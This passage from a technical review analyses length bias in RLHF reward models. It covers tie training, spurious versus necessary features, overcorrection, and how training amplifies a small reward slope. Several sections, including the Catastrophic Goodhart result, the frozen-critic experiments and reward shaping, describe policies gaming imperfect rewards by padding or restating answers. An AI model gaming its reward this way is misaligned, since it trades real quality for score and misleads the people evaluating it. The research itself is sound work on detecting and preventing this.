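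The word "generically" excludes the important case where the two terms cancel. This can happen when both are positive, because one is subtracted from the other. In the earlier example of judges who care only about quality, if chosen responses lead by 0.2 in quality and 0.1 in length, the expression is 1 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.2, which is zero. The terms cancel like this whenever the judges' choices follow a Bradley-Terry model based on quality alone, because logistic regression with unlimited data then recovers their true weights, including the zero on length. So both sources can be present in data that produce no bias. Bias depends on whether the chosen responses are longer than their quality explains. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper by its authors, goes too far if read as saying that bias is unavoidable.

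If chosen responses led by 0.2 in length instead, the model would give length and quality the same weight, about 0.27 each. If a researcher discarded pairs until chosen and rejected responses were equally long on average, but longer responses were still usually better, the model would learn to penalize length, with a weight of about −0.27. That would fit the slightly negative correlations with length (−0.13 and −0.09) that Singhal and colleagues got after balancing WebGPT and Stack Exchange, though correlations this small could have other causes.

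### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues propose adding ties to the training data. A tie is a pair of responses that are equally good but differ in spurious features. Each tie either gets a random winner or appears twice, once with each response as the winner. The loss function doesn't change.

Random labels can teach the model to rely less on length when the two responses are tied, meaning equally good. Suppose the model scores the longer response in a tie two points higher. When the label agrees with the model, training on the pair widens the gap with a weight of 0.12. When the label disagrees, training narrows the gap with a weight of 0.88. The average effect is a push of 0.38 towards a smaller gap, which disappears only when the gap is zero. Quality can't contribute to the gap because the responses are equally good, so the model has to rely less on length to close it. A tie also weakens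 an unjustified penalty on length, whereas the product of experts can create one.

In the simplest case of the theory, ties shrink the weight on spurious features to at most this fraction of its former size:

αλ / (αλ + (1 − α)σ²)

Here α is the share of ordinary pairs in the training data, λ is the mean square difference in the spurious feature among ordinary pairs, and σ² is the same quantity among ties. If a quarter of the data are ties and λ and σ² are equal, the weight falls to 75%. If σ² is five times as large as λ, it falls to 37.5%. Ties therefore reduce the weight more when their two responses differ more in the spurious feature.

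Moya and colleagues tested this by training a 1-billion-parameter language model to choose between two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determined which was better, and details such as the building's age and the size of the lobby were only correlated with them. They then tested the model with that correlation intact, removed and reversed. The last row comes from their post, where the tied pairs had little useful contrast in the irrelevant details.

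| Training data | Correlation intact | Removed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92% | 83% | 87% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91% | 82% | 77% |

The models trained with ties had more training data, but that can't explain the gap between the last two rows, since both had the same number of ties. In a related experiment with a small neural network, adding more ordinary data didn't help. The network's accuracy on pairs with the correlation reversed stayed at about 25% as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. It reached about 70% when ties made up a quarter of the data.

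### Which ties help most?

If the model already scores both responses in a tie equally, training on it changes nothing. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses this to pick ties from a large pool. The method trains a model on ordinary pairs, measures the gap between its scores for the two responses in each candidate tie, and keeps the ties with the largest gaps. A larger gap produces a stronger training update, which is also more likely to affect the features the model relies on if the ties vary in the same directions as the ordinary pairs. Some ties can make the model rely more on spurious features, because reducing the weight on one may raise the weight on another. A method that needs more compute estimates this effect for each tie, but in the language-model tests it did no better than choosing the largest gaps.

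On the hotel task, selecting 500 ties with the simple rule gave 92.1% accuracy when the correlation was reversed, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ties. Even 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. In the other task, the safer of two responses was always preferred, and it usually had more emojis in training but fewer in the test. The simple rule gave 68.4% accuracy on that task, compared with 59.3% for random ties.

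In both tasks the researchers built the ties by swapping a hotel's irrelevant details or deleting emojis, so they knew the responses were about equally good. In natural data, a large gap could also reflect a real difference in quality. Selecting the largest gaps would then favour pairs wrongly treated as ties, and training on them would teach the model to ignore quality.

Tie training labels near-ties at random instead of having someone decide which response is slightly better. According to the post on tie training, judges are most likely to be swayed by appearances in close calls, so their labels would tend to favour the spurious feature. Random labels avoid this. They also work on features that nobody has listed, as long as some of the ties happen to differ in them. But someone still has to judge that the two responses are equally good, and if a careful judge has blind spots, the choice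 of ties will reflect them.

Liu and colleagues label ties without a judge by pairing two responses to other prompts, which tie because neither answers the question. They also add pairs in which an on-topic response beats an off-topic one, similar to Singhal and colleagues' random pairs. Accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. A policy trained with the new reward model won 52.5% of length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, up from 33.5%. These are the best results covered here for ties on natural data, but they don't show how much of the gain came from the ties.

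Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* that adding tied pairs to ordinary DPO made models worse at translation and summarization. The decline disappeared when they replaced the Bradley-Terry model with one that gives ties their own probability. The size of the DPO results may also not carry over to separate reward models. According to *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, the rewards implicit in a language model rely more on superficial word-level cues than those of a reward model with its own scoring layer, so ties may have less to correct in separate reward models.

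It is hard to build a tie between two responses that differ only in length, because one first has to decide how much the extra words affect quality. Deleting emojis leaves a response's content unchanged, but shortening a response usually removes some content, and lengthening it adds either content or padding.

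## Is length a shortcut or a part of quality?

A longer answer often covers more of the question, so it is hard to say how much the extra words add to quality. Length differs from NLI shortcuts in degree, since a careful reader also uses word overlap and negation to judge entailment, and removing overlap from a classifier does damage too. However, length has complications that the NLI features mostly lack.

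### Irrelevant features and necessary features

Joshi, Pan and He pointed out in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) that researchers call two different kinds of feature "spurious". One kind is like a director's name in a film review. A classifier may learn that "Spielberg" goes with praise, but changing the name wouldn't make the review less positive. The other kind is like the word "not" in natural language inference (NLI). Nobody could tell that the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" without seeing the "not".

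Joshi and colleagues define the difference with two probabilities borrowed from the study of causation:

probability of necessity = P(replacing the feature changes the label | feature and label both present)

probability of sufficiency = P(adding the feature produces the label | feature and label both absent)

A director's name has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency, so it is irrelevant to the label. "Not" often has a high probability of necessity for contradiction but a low probability of sufficiency, because many hypotheses contain "not" without contradicting the premise. Word overlap is similar. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor", but replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the hypothesis makes the label neutral. Joshi and colleagues call a feature spurious if it isn't sufficient, so "not" and word overlap are spurious even though a perfect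 classifier would use them.

They then tested two common remedies on RoBERTa-large, a stronger successor to BERT. For comparison, they created an irrelevant feature by adding "!!" to some MNLI hypotheses, mostly neutral ones. To test the first remedy, balancing, they trained the model only on high-overlap pairs, with all labels equally common, and tested it on low-overlap pairs. It did poorly, especially on entailed pairs, although overlap had not predicted the label in training. The same experiment with "!!" showed no large difference between the groups. This is probably because high-overlap and low-overlap pairs require different knowledge. For example, a high-overlap pair may require the knowledge that "the whole week" means "the entire week", and a low-overlap pair the knowledge that northern Canada is cold.

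The second remedy erased the feature from the model's internal representation by repeatedly finding a direction that revealed it and projecting that direction out. Erasing "!!" reduced accuracy only slightly, but erasing overlap caused a large drop on the reported pairs, which included non-entailed pairs with high overlap. Training with the product of experts doesn't erase overlap in this way. Overlap was at least as easy to read off the representation afterward as before (4.2 against 3.5 on a measure where higher means easier), presumably because the model still needed it in combination with other features.

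### Two tests of the same shortcut

Necessary features are also harder to test. To test for reliance on a director's name, one can change the name and check that the prediction stays the same. But changing the overlap often should change the prediction, so a challenge set has to keep the overlap high and vary something else, which may be difficult for reasons unrelated to overlap.

Joshi and colleagues compared HANS with ordinary MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis words also occur in the premise. On the non-entailed pairs, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on HANS and 93.6% on MNLI, while BERT scored 12.9% and 82.5%. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as passives and sentences that begin with "Probably", so some of the failures on HANS may come from unfamiliar grammar instead of reliance on overlap. Fixed test sets like HANS therefore measure NLI debiasing less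 clearly than they seemed to.

### Correlation and influence

In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) distinguishes two easily confused properties. A feature is informative if knowing it changes the odds of a label. A label is invariant to a feature if changing the feature never changes the label.

Suppose restaurant reviewers tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. The word "pizza" then helps predict whether a review is positive, but replacing it with "sushi" doesn't change a review's sentiment. Now suppose that half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones contain a negated verb, as in "wasn't disappointing" and "wasn't great". Negation then doesn't help predict sentiment, yet deleting it reverses the sentiment of each of these reviews. Whether a feature predicts the label is therefore a separate question from whether changing the feature changes the label. Eisenstein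 concludes that statistics alone can't identify the harmful correlations, and that someone has to apply knowledge of the task.

The usual audit of a reward model measures the correlation between score and length, which shows how informative each is about the other. We would like to know whether adding words that contribute nothing raises the score, which is closer to a test of invariance.

### What is different about length

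Joshi and colleagues mention text length as a possible feature in their framework, but their definitions are awkward to apply to it. A preferred response that is longer than its rival would probably still win without its greeting and a repeated summary, but probably not without the last three steps of its instructions. Deleting "not" is one definite edit, whereas an answer can be shortened in many ways that affect its quality differently.

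How much length is useful also depends on the prompt. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) measures verbosity as the length beyond a minimal sufficient answer, which might be one word for a question about a capital city and several pages for a tutorial. Users also sometimes ask for long, detailed answers, as Zhao and colleagues note. A single correction for length will therefore be too strong for some prompts and too weak for others. Bu and colleagues try to handle this with a method that, as Zheng and colleagues describe it, separates a length reward from a quality reward and recombines them to suit each query.

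Finally, people may value length in itself. An NLI label that follows word overlap and contradicts the meaning of the sentences is wrong by the definition of entailment, but no such definition makes a user wrong for enjoying a fuller answer. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the correlation between human preference and length should be zero. Rewarding length can even improve quality, as when Singhal and colleagues rewarded length alone and the policy's answers got slightly better.

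### An example with content and padding

A small model shows what goes wrong when a correction treats all length alike. Suppose that a response's length is the sum of its content c and its padding p:

length = c + p

In this example, content (c) and padding (p) are independent, each measured as a difference from its average and with variance 1. The true reward is c, because padding is worthless. The reward model has learned c + 0.5p, so a unit of padding raises its score half as much as a unit of content.

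A researcher who can't see c and p separately fits a straight line to score against length. Its slope is the covariance of score and length divided by the variance of length:

(1 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.75

Subtracting 0.75 times the length from the score gives

c + 0.5p − 0.75(c + p) = 0.25c − 0.25p

The new score has zero correlation with length, so it passes the usual audit. But it has lost three quarters of its reward for content, and it penalizes padding as strongly as it rewards content. Its correlation with the true reward has fallen from 0.89 to 0.71. If c and p are normally distributed, the chance of ranking two random responses correctly falls from 85% to 75%. Rescaling the scores wouldn't help, since it doesn't change any rankings.

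Subtracting 0.5 times the length would have worked much better. It leaves 0.5c, which ranks every pair correctly and only needs doubling to recover c. This score has a correlation of 0.71 with length because content does. A test that required zero correlation would therefore reject a perfect reward model and accept the worse one. Eisenstein's distinction between correlation with length and response to padding applies here too, since adding padding lowers the "debiased" score but doesn't change the perfect one.

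The researcher can't determine from the scores and lengths alone that 0.5 is the number to use instead of 0.75. That requires measuring padding separately, at least on a sample of responses. A regression of the score on content and padding together would recover their weights of 1 and 0.5, and the researcher could then subtract 0.5p without changing the reward for content.

### Two ways to overcorrect

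Overcorrection is debiasing that removes information about quality along with the bias. Lamparth and colleagues identify it by a fall in the trained policy's true reward when the policy hasn't shifted to exploiting another spurious feature. They trace it to two causes. The first is subtracting too much for an irrelevant feature. An NLI analogue is the artificial token of Clark and colleagues, which the main model learned to count against the label it indicated. The second is treating a feature as irrelevant when it directly affects quality, which is the mistake in the example above.

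A flat penalty on length can make a policy less accurate. Li and colleagues tested one on the same nine benchmarks as the product of experts, subtracting 0.001 per token from the reward during PPO. One policy's average accuracy fell from 62.8% before PPO to 61.4% with the penalty, but rose to 63.3% without it. The penalized policy's accuracy fell from 70.1% to 60.4% on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and from 83.9% to 76.0% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Maths solutions need room for their working, so the penalty may have discouraged useful steps. But this policy improved on a reading test, and a second policy's average was almost the same with the penalty as without it (56.5% against 56.9%), so the effect of a flat penalty seems to depend on the policy and the task.

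### Why preferences can't separate the two parts

More comparisons alone wouldn't solve the problem. If responses with more content usually also have more padding, the two are hard to tell apart, like quality and artifacts in Liu and colleagues' analysis.

Suppose, though, that the data are varied enough for the reward model to distinguish content from padding, and that the judges choose according to c + 0.5p. More comparisons will then give a more precise estimate of the 0.5, but they can't show whether the judges were skimming and mistook bulk for substance, or whether they like a chatty style and a good assistant should provide it. The reward model should learn the 0.5 in the second case but not in the first, even though the labels are identical in both.

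Lamparth and colleagues describe length as affecting quality directly, through comprehensiveness, and indirectly, through features such as hedging and flattery. They argue that preference data don't fully identify this causal structure. Separating the direct and indirect effects requires additional evidence, such as experiments that change one feature at a time or reliable labels of true quality, or assumptions about what stays constant across datasets.

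### Counterfactual pairs

One way to get that extra information is to rewrite a response at a different length while keeping its content the same. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, had a language model write such versions, as well as versions with different content and similar length. They flagged a comparison as biased if a reward model's choice flipped in more than half of the tests that changed only length. This happened in 47.43% of 49,861 comparisons. They had kept only pairs in which the preferred response was clearly longer, so this figure isn't an estimate for preference data in general.

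They then retrained the reward model on the flipped pairs and on pairs in which a response was preferred to a degraded version of similar length. A policy trained with the new reward model wrote answers about half as long, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. The reward model's own accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3% on comparisons where people had preferred a much shorter response, and it averaged 50.6% on the first version of RewardBench. Guessing would score about 50% on both. The retraining clearly reduced the preference for length, but these results are little evidence that the reward model had become good at judging content.

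The method also assumes that content and length separate cleanly, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. They are hard to separate even in a short example. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates verbosity with a sentence about the benefits of exercise and a longer rewrite of it. The rewrite also recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day, which the original doesn't mention, so someone who preferred the rewrite might be responding to the advice rather than the length.

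### Outcome labels

When a problem has an answer key, researchers can vary the length of a solution while holding its correctness fixed. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) did this with GSM8K in *One Bias After Another*. For each problem, they collected a correct solution, an incorrect one of similar length and a wordier version of the correct one. The wordier versions averaged 477 words, compared with 171 for the originals. Their stated aim was to ensure that wordiness alone couldn't make a reward model prefer a wrong answer, not to make reward models neutral about length in general.

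An older reward model was biased toward long responses. It was no better than chance at telling the ordinary correct solutions from the incorrect ones, but it often preferred the wordy correct solutions. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes ranked a short wrong solution above a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbose responses, so this looks like overcorrection. A wrong answer to a grade-school problem is surely worse than a correct one that runs to 477 words, even if the length is arguably unwelcome.

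Fein and colleagues reduced both biases by projecting a "length direction" out of the reward model's internal representation, without a significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. Joshi and colleagues had found that removing word overlap in a similar way was harmful. The results may differ because Fein and colleagues found their direction by comparing wordy and concise correct solutions to the same problem, so it probably captured mostly padding. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) also uses correctness labels, fitting its length corrections separately for correct and incorrect answers to preserve the gap between the two groups.

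### Ratings of content

For open-ended questions without an answer key, people can mark which parts of a response are useful. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025), two of the researchers labelled passages in 500 responses from ten language models. About 18% of the material was irrelevant and another 5.2% was conversational filler. Most of the rest was the minimal answer or additional information. Labels like these give roughly the separate measurement of padding that the example called for. The annotators disagreed most about redundant information, especially when it was mixed with the answer and useful additions, so the boundary between content and padding is unclear even to people looking for it.

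### How much of the human preference for length reflects information?

People tend to choose longer responses in ordinary comparisons, but the strength of this preference varies. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores how strongly human choices favor a trait, with zero meaning no preference. Being "more verbose" scored 0.34 in the MultiPref dataset, 0.26 in PRISM and 0.16 in general data from a chatbot arena. This twofold range is a reason to doubt that any fixed correction would suit every dataset. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also finds a "consistent but modest" link to length, too weak to separate chosen from rejected responses. These figures don't show whether people wanted length or information, because the two rise together in natural responses.

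Bharadwaj and colleagues came closer to an answer by asking people to choose between the responses in their rewritten pairs, 100 for each of five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with human choices (−0.12) and clearly positively with a reward model's choices (0.36). The models they tested preferred the wordier version 60.1% of the time. If people like longer responses in ordinary data but don't like extra wordiness on its own, most of what they value is probably the information. This evidence is thin because the −0.12 averages over all five features and comes from different data. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work in which human annotators often preferred the longer response even when the content was the same.

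Experiments with AI judges, which can also supply preference labels, suggest that length is partly a shortcut and partly a component of quality. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 judge its own responses. Responses lost more often when they were repeated three times and won more often when GPT-4 was asked for more detail, so it wasn't just counting words. But *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three AI judges favored responses expanded mostly with filler, with bias scores between 0.24 and 0.44. In 88% to 100% of cases, the same judges preferred a complete answer to one cut to about 40% of its length. This preference is weak evidence of good judgment, because a judge that only counted words would make the same choice.

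If people legitimately value some of these features, a debiased reward model should prefer them as much as people do, rather than not at all. Bharadwaj and colleagues apply this standard to their own method, which trains reward models on extra pairs where the response with the feature always loses. For length, the method reduced disagreement with the human majority by 3.4 percentage points. But it overcorrected for list formatting, where the reward models had already matched people's preference, and disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

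## Why does a continuous feature leave the policy something to exploit?

Even if everyone agreed on how much credit a longer answer deserves, a correction would still have to remove exactly the excess. This is easier when a feature is either present or absent. In NLI, researchers can sort training pairs into six cells, by label and by whether the hypothesis contains a negation, and discard pairs until the three labels are equally common both with and without a negation. Negation then no longer predicts the label. Length takes too many values to sort this way. Researchers can instead group pairs by how much longer the chosen response is, as Singhal and colleagues did, but each group still covers a range of differences, and very large differences are too rare to balance.

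A yes-or-no feature also limits what a policy can gain. Suppose a reward model adds 0.05 to any response that opens with a greeting, and 10% of the reference policy's responses do. With a KL coefficient β of 0.05, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a greeting by e, or about 2.7, so 23% of its responses have one. A larger bonus could raise that share to at most 100%, and a second greeting in the same response would earn no extra reward.

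If the reward model instead adds 0.001 per token, a longer response always scores a little more, and responses can get much longer. *SnowballCost* (2026) gives the 99th percentile of response length in three public chat datasets as 861, 1,561 and 2,464 tokens, while current services allow single responses of 128,000 tokens or more.

Some NLI features, such as word overlap, are also continuous. But overlap can't exceed 100%, and no one rewrote the test pairs to increase it.

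### Zero correlation can hide a bias

Many corrections aim for zero correlation between score and length, but correlation only measures how well a straight line fits. Suppose responses of 100, 200 and 300 tokens are equally common, and the reward model gives them 1, 0 and 1 points regardless of content. The correlation is zero, so subtracting the best-fitting line leaves the gaps between scores unchanged. A policy that usually writes 200 tokens can still gain a full point by writing 100 or 300 tokens instead.

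A more flexible curve would capture the dependence in this example, and Li and colleagues' information-theoretic method targets dependence of any shape. But the result still depends on which responses the researcher compares.

### Pooling prompts can hide a slope

Take two prompts with two responses each:

| Prompt | Length in tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2.0 |
| A | 200 | 3.0 |
| B | 300 | 1.5 |
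| B | 400 | 2.5 |

For each prompt, the longer response has 100 more tokens and scores one point higher. But across all four responses, the correlation between length and score is zero, because the responses to prompt B are longer and score lower on average, which offsets the positive relationship within each prompt. The covariance within prompts is 25, and the covariance between the prompts' averages is −25.

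The policy responds only to the slope within prompts, because it never chooses between an answer to prompt A and an answer to prompt B. Best-of-N selection would pick the longer response for both prompts. Adding half a point to both B scores would make the pooled correlation positive without changing the ideal policy, because adding the same constant to every score for a prompt has no effect on that policy.

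Lamparth and colleagues propose a corrected measure that avoids this problem by subtracting each prompt's average from both the scores and the lengths. They also found the problem in practice. A published length correction nearly removed the pooled correlation between score and length, but scores still varied with length within prompts.

### Lengths outside the data

A correction fitted to observed responses also relies on an assumption about longer ones. Suppose the reward model adds 0.001 points per token at every length, and a researcher fits a curve that removes this bias perfectly up to 1,561 tokens, then holds the correction constant. A response of 3,000 tokens still gets about 1.4 extra points for its length. Extending the correction in a straight line would work here, but only because the bias is linear. If the length bias levels off at 2,000 tokens, the extended line will penalize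 responses beyond that length too much.

Refitting the correction as the policy changes helps with this. When evaluating trained models, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) puts rewards and lengths on a common scale for each prompt, fits a line to each model's own outputs, and subtracts the part of the reward that the line predicts from length. This accounts for both the prompt and the policy's new lengths, but it removes only the linear part of the dependence, so the remaining improvement may still come partly from verbosity.

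### How training amplifies a small slope

To see how much a small leftover slope matters, suppose the reference policy's response lengths L for one prompt follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The reward contains a term aL, and the rest of the reward is unrelated to length. The ideal policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(r/β), so the probability of length L becomes proportional to

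exp(−(L − m)² / 2s² + aL/β)

Completing the square turns this, apart from a constant factor, into

exp(−(L − m − as²/β)² / 2s²)

This is again a normal distribution with standard deviation s, but its mean has moved by

change in mean length = a × s² / β

If a is 0.001 per token, s is 50 tokens and β is 0.05, the mean rises by 0.001 × 2,500 / 0.05 = 50 tokens. That is one standard deviation, so a response of average length is now longer than 84% of the reference policy's responses.

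An audit could easily miss a slope this small. A 50-token difference in length changes the score by only 0.05. If the scores of different responses to the prompt have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation with length is 0.05, and length explains 0.25% of their variance. Best-of-N selection wouldn't reveal much either. If the scores are also normally distributed, choosing the best of 16 responses would increase the average length by only about 4 tokens.

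The formula also shows why a reward model's residual bias isn't enough to predict what a policy will do. Lowering β from 0.05 to 0.01 cancels the effect of removing 80% of the slope on the final length. The spread of the reference policy's lengths matters even more because it is squared. For a prompt whose responses have a standard deviation of 200 tokens instead of 50, the same slope and the original β would add 800 tokens.

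Lamparth and colleagues give the general result for a reward with several normally distributed features. It implies that rewarding content also lengthens responses if content and length are correlated in the reference policy. So a longer response after training isn't by itself evidence of bias, because even a perfect reward model could produce it.

### Real lengths have long tails

Response lengths vary much more than they would under a normal distribution, which would make very long responses so rare that the policy would hardly ever write them, even with a reward for length. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 responses to each of 1,000 chat prompts. On average, the 99th percentile of length was 10.8 times the median. A log-t distribution, in which the probability of extreme lengths falls off very slowly, fitted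 the lengths for 93.1% of the prompts.

With such a tail, the calculation above understates the problem. At a slope of 0.001 and a β of 0.05, an extra 1,000 tokens multiplies a response's relative probability by e^20, or almost 500 million. If the probability of long responses falls more slowly than this factor grows, the ideal policy writes nearly every response close to the token limit. Actual training usually stops far short of the ideal policy, but the KL penalty still offers less protection than the normal distribution suggests.

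*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for rewards in general. If the scores of the reference policy's responses have a heavy tail, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from that policy. Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference policy, but produces responses with enormous scores slightly more often. If the tail is light, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the gain in score. The proof doesn't show that training would find these policies.

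Kwa and colleagues then sampled scores from two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. However, the responses they sampled from a language model had at most 133 tokens, and the random token sequences they tested all had 1,024, so neither sample could show how very long responses would score.

### ODIN's two heads

*ODIN* (2024) was an early attempt to remove length from the reward model itself. It trains one language model with two output layers, or heads, one for quality and one for length. The sum of their scores has to predict people's choices under the Bradley-Terry model, as in the product of experts. An additional loss pushes the length head's scores to correlate strongly with length and pushes the quality head's correlation with length towards zero. Another term keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles. After training, the researchers discard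 the length head and train the policy on the quality score alone.

The ODIN paper tested its reward model on OpenAssistant, a collection of human-ranked chatbot responses. The quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, and accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. When GPT-4 compared policies of similar length, those trained with ODIN generally did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even one with a length penalty or capped rewards. Eight student raters also preferred ODIN's responses.

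But ODIN's reward model still favored longer responses. It ranked 82.4% of pairs correctly when people had preferred the longer response and 45.4% when they had preferred the shorter one, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for the ordinary reward model. Since people preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, these figures imply that ODIN chose the longer response in about 73% of pairs and the ordinary model in about 78%. Some of this tendency may be justified, but it was strong even though the correlation between reward and length was near zero. One likely reason is that ODIN calculates its correlations within a training batch, which mixes responses to different prompts.

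ODIN notes another limitation of such corrections when discussing why a length penalty is hard to set. The covariance between reward and length can keep changing during reinforcement learning, as the policy's responses change. ODIN argues that building the correction into the reward model is more reliable. But its method also removes the correlation on a fixed set of responses, so it has the same limitation.

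### A frozen critic as the reward

*Unlocking the Critic*, from September 2026, tracked how a policy behaved with different amounts of length bias left in its reward. The reward came from a critic, a model that PPO normally trains alongside the policy to predict the final reward from the text so far. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter critic on about 560,000 solutions to maths problems, each marked by an automatic answer checker. They then froze the critic and used its prediction as the only reward for further training. Because the critic learned from checked answers rather than preferences, nobody's taste for longer or shorter solutions affected its training. The further training had no KL penalty, so the formula for the change in length doesn't apply.

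The critic's scores fell steeply with length, from an average of 0.88 for the shortest tenth of solutions to 0.13 for those that reached the token limit. Most of this drop was justified, since accuracy fell from 92% to 14% over the same range. But the critic was also biased towards short solutions. Among solutions to the same problem that were all correct or all incorrect, longer ones still scored lower, with a correlation of −0.43 between length and score.

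When the researchers used the raw score as the reward, the policy's responses became 73% shorter within 100 steps. The average score went from 0.19 above the policy's true accuracy to 0.70 above it. Accuracy on held-out problems fell by 17 points by step 100 and by 32 points by step 230. This run used an earlier policy and critic and a higher token limit than the other runs, so its numbers aren't directly comparable.

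To correct the bias, the researchers sorted solutions into ten groups by length. In each group, they measured how far the correct solutions scored above or below the average for all correct solutions, did the same for the incorrect ones, and averaged the two results. Subtracting this average from the score removes the trend that the two classes share, while mostly preserving the gap between right and wrong answers. But the two classes had different trends, so one correction couldn't remove both. Afterwards, score and length still correlated at −0.26 among correct solutions and +0.22 among incorrect ones. A policy could raise its score by shortening its correct solutions or lengthening its wrong ones.

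The researchers then trained four policies on the continuous score, applying none of the correction, all of it, or only the part for solutions up to a certain length. They measured debiasing strength as the typical size of the correction among solutions to the same problem, relative to the score gap between correct and incorrect solutions. The accuracies below are for AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition problems. The starting policy scored 21.2% on it. The last row is for a yes-or-no version of the reward.

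| Reward | Steps | Change in length | Peak accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, strength 0% | 87 | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| Continuous, strength 16% | 141 | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| Continuous, strength 34% | 220 | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| Continuous, strength 56% | 257 | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |
| Yes-or-no, mean of three runs | 310–378 | within 13% | 25.7% | 21.2% |

The correction reversed the drift in length, with the policy's responses getting shorter without it and longer when it was applied in full. The full correction adds up to 0.129 to the scores of long solutions and subtracts up to 0.108 from those of short ones. If the critic's penalty for length is weaker on the policy's new responses than on the ones used for fitting, the correction becomes a reward for length. The most strongly debiased runs lasted for the most steps, so the sizes of the changes can't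 be compared fairly, but differences in duration can't easily explain the change of direction.

Some strength between 16% and 34% might have kept length roughly constant. The policy trained at 16% came close, and it was the only one of the four to finish above its starting accuracy. But the audit of the critic didn't identify that strength in advance, and the researchers found out only by training the policies.

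The most strongly debiased run reached the highest accuracy in the study, above the 25.0% peak of ordinary PPO with checked answers. A single evaluation on 30 problems is noisy, but a second run at the same debiasing strength with a different training algorithm also peaked high, at 28.3%, before falling to 15.8%. By the end of the first run, 97% of responses hit the token limit, and the average response stated its answer 68 times, up from 1.8 at the start. The decline in accuracy followed the number of restatements more closely than it followed length (correlations of −0.87 and −0.51), so the growth in length was only part of the problem.

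### What does a threshold give up?

The yes-or-no reward in the last row gives a solution 1 point if its debiased score exceeds 0.5215 and 0 otherwise. The researchers chose this cut-off so that the share of solutions above it matched the share that were correct in a sample of 512. Once a solution is above the cut-off, raising its score further by changing its length adds no reward. This makes the reward more like the output of an NLI classifier, where a small leftover bias changes the predicted label only in close cases.

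Debiasing is still necessary with a threshold, because length can move a solution across it. In a run with a threshold of 0.6 and no length correction, responses became 20% shorter in 100 steps and accuracy fell by about 4 points. With both the threshold and the length correction, the three runs stayed stable for more than 300 steps.

Staying stable was a modest achievement here because the policy had little left to learn. It had already been trained for 700 steps with checked answers. Another 300 steps raised its average accuracy on four benchmarks from 40.0% to 41.1% in the only yes-or-no run tested on all four, and to 41.8% with ordinary PPO. On AIME 2026, the average score of the three yes-or-no runs was the same at the end as at the start.

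The threshold also discards information, because it treats a solution that barely passes the same as one the critic scores highly. None of the three runs came near the 29.2% peak of the continuous reward. Someone who could reliably stop the continuous run at its peak would have got a better policy.

The cut-off also became less accurate as the policy changed. At first, the share of solutions that earned the reward was at most one percentage point above the share that were correct. By step 300, the difference was about 5 points. The critic still ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones about as well as before, so the problem was where the cut-off was set. Replacing the critic's score with the answer checker's result on a random half of the solutions reduced the difference to 1.3 points.

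A threshold is harder to set for a reward model trained on preferences than for the critic. The critic estimates the probability that a solution is correct, which means the same thing for every problem. Preferences determine scores only up to a constant for each prompt, so a score of 2 might be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. A developer could compare each response's score with that of a reference response to the same prompt, but would still have to decide how much better is good enough, without an answer key to check against in open-ended writing.

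A less drastic option is to let the reward rise and then level off. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) reports that a lower ceiling on the reward reduced exploitation during PPO. S-shaped rewards worked better when they were steepest near the starting policy's scores, which let the policy learn quickly at first. A ceiling preserves differences between ordinary responses, but a length bias can still affect rewards below it. The ceiling also needs tuning. In ODIN's experiments, a suitable ceiling improved the ordinary reward model's results, while one that was too low kept the policy from learning to write better responses.

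## How does a policy's search differ from a fixed distribution shift?

HANS tests every classifier on the same pairs, whether the classifier has stopped relying on word overlap or picked up a different shortcut. A reward model's inputs are not fixed during policy training, because training makes the policy write high-scoring responses more often. Any change to the reward model therefore also changes the responses it will score. If the score still rises slightly with length after debiasing, training makes responses longer. Any other property that the reward model overvalues also becomes more common, including one that is simply present or absent.

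For a classifier on a fixed test set, average error matters, since test accuracy weights each error by how common it is in the test data. For a reward model, errors among the highest-scoring responses matter most. The ideal policy gives exponentially more weight to responses with higher scores, so overrated responses tend to make up a larger share of its output than of the test set.

### A rare flaw and a large search

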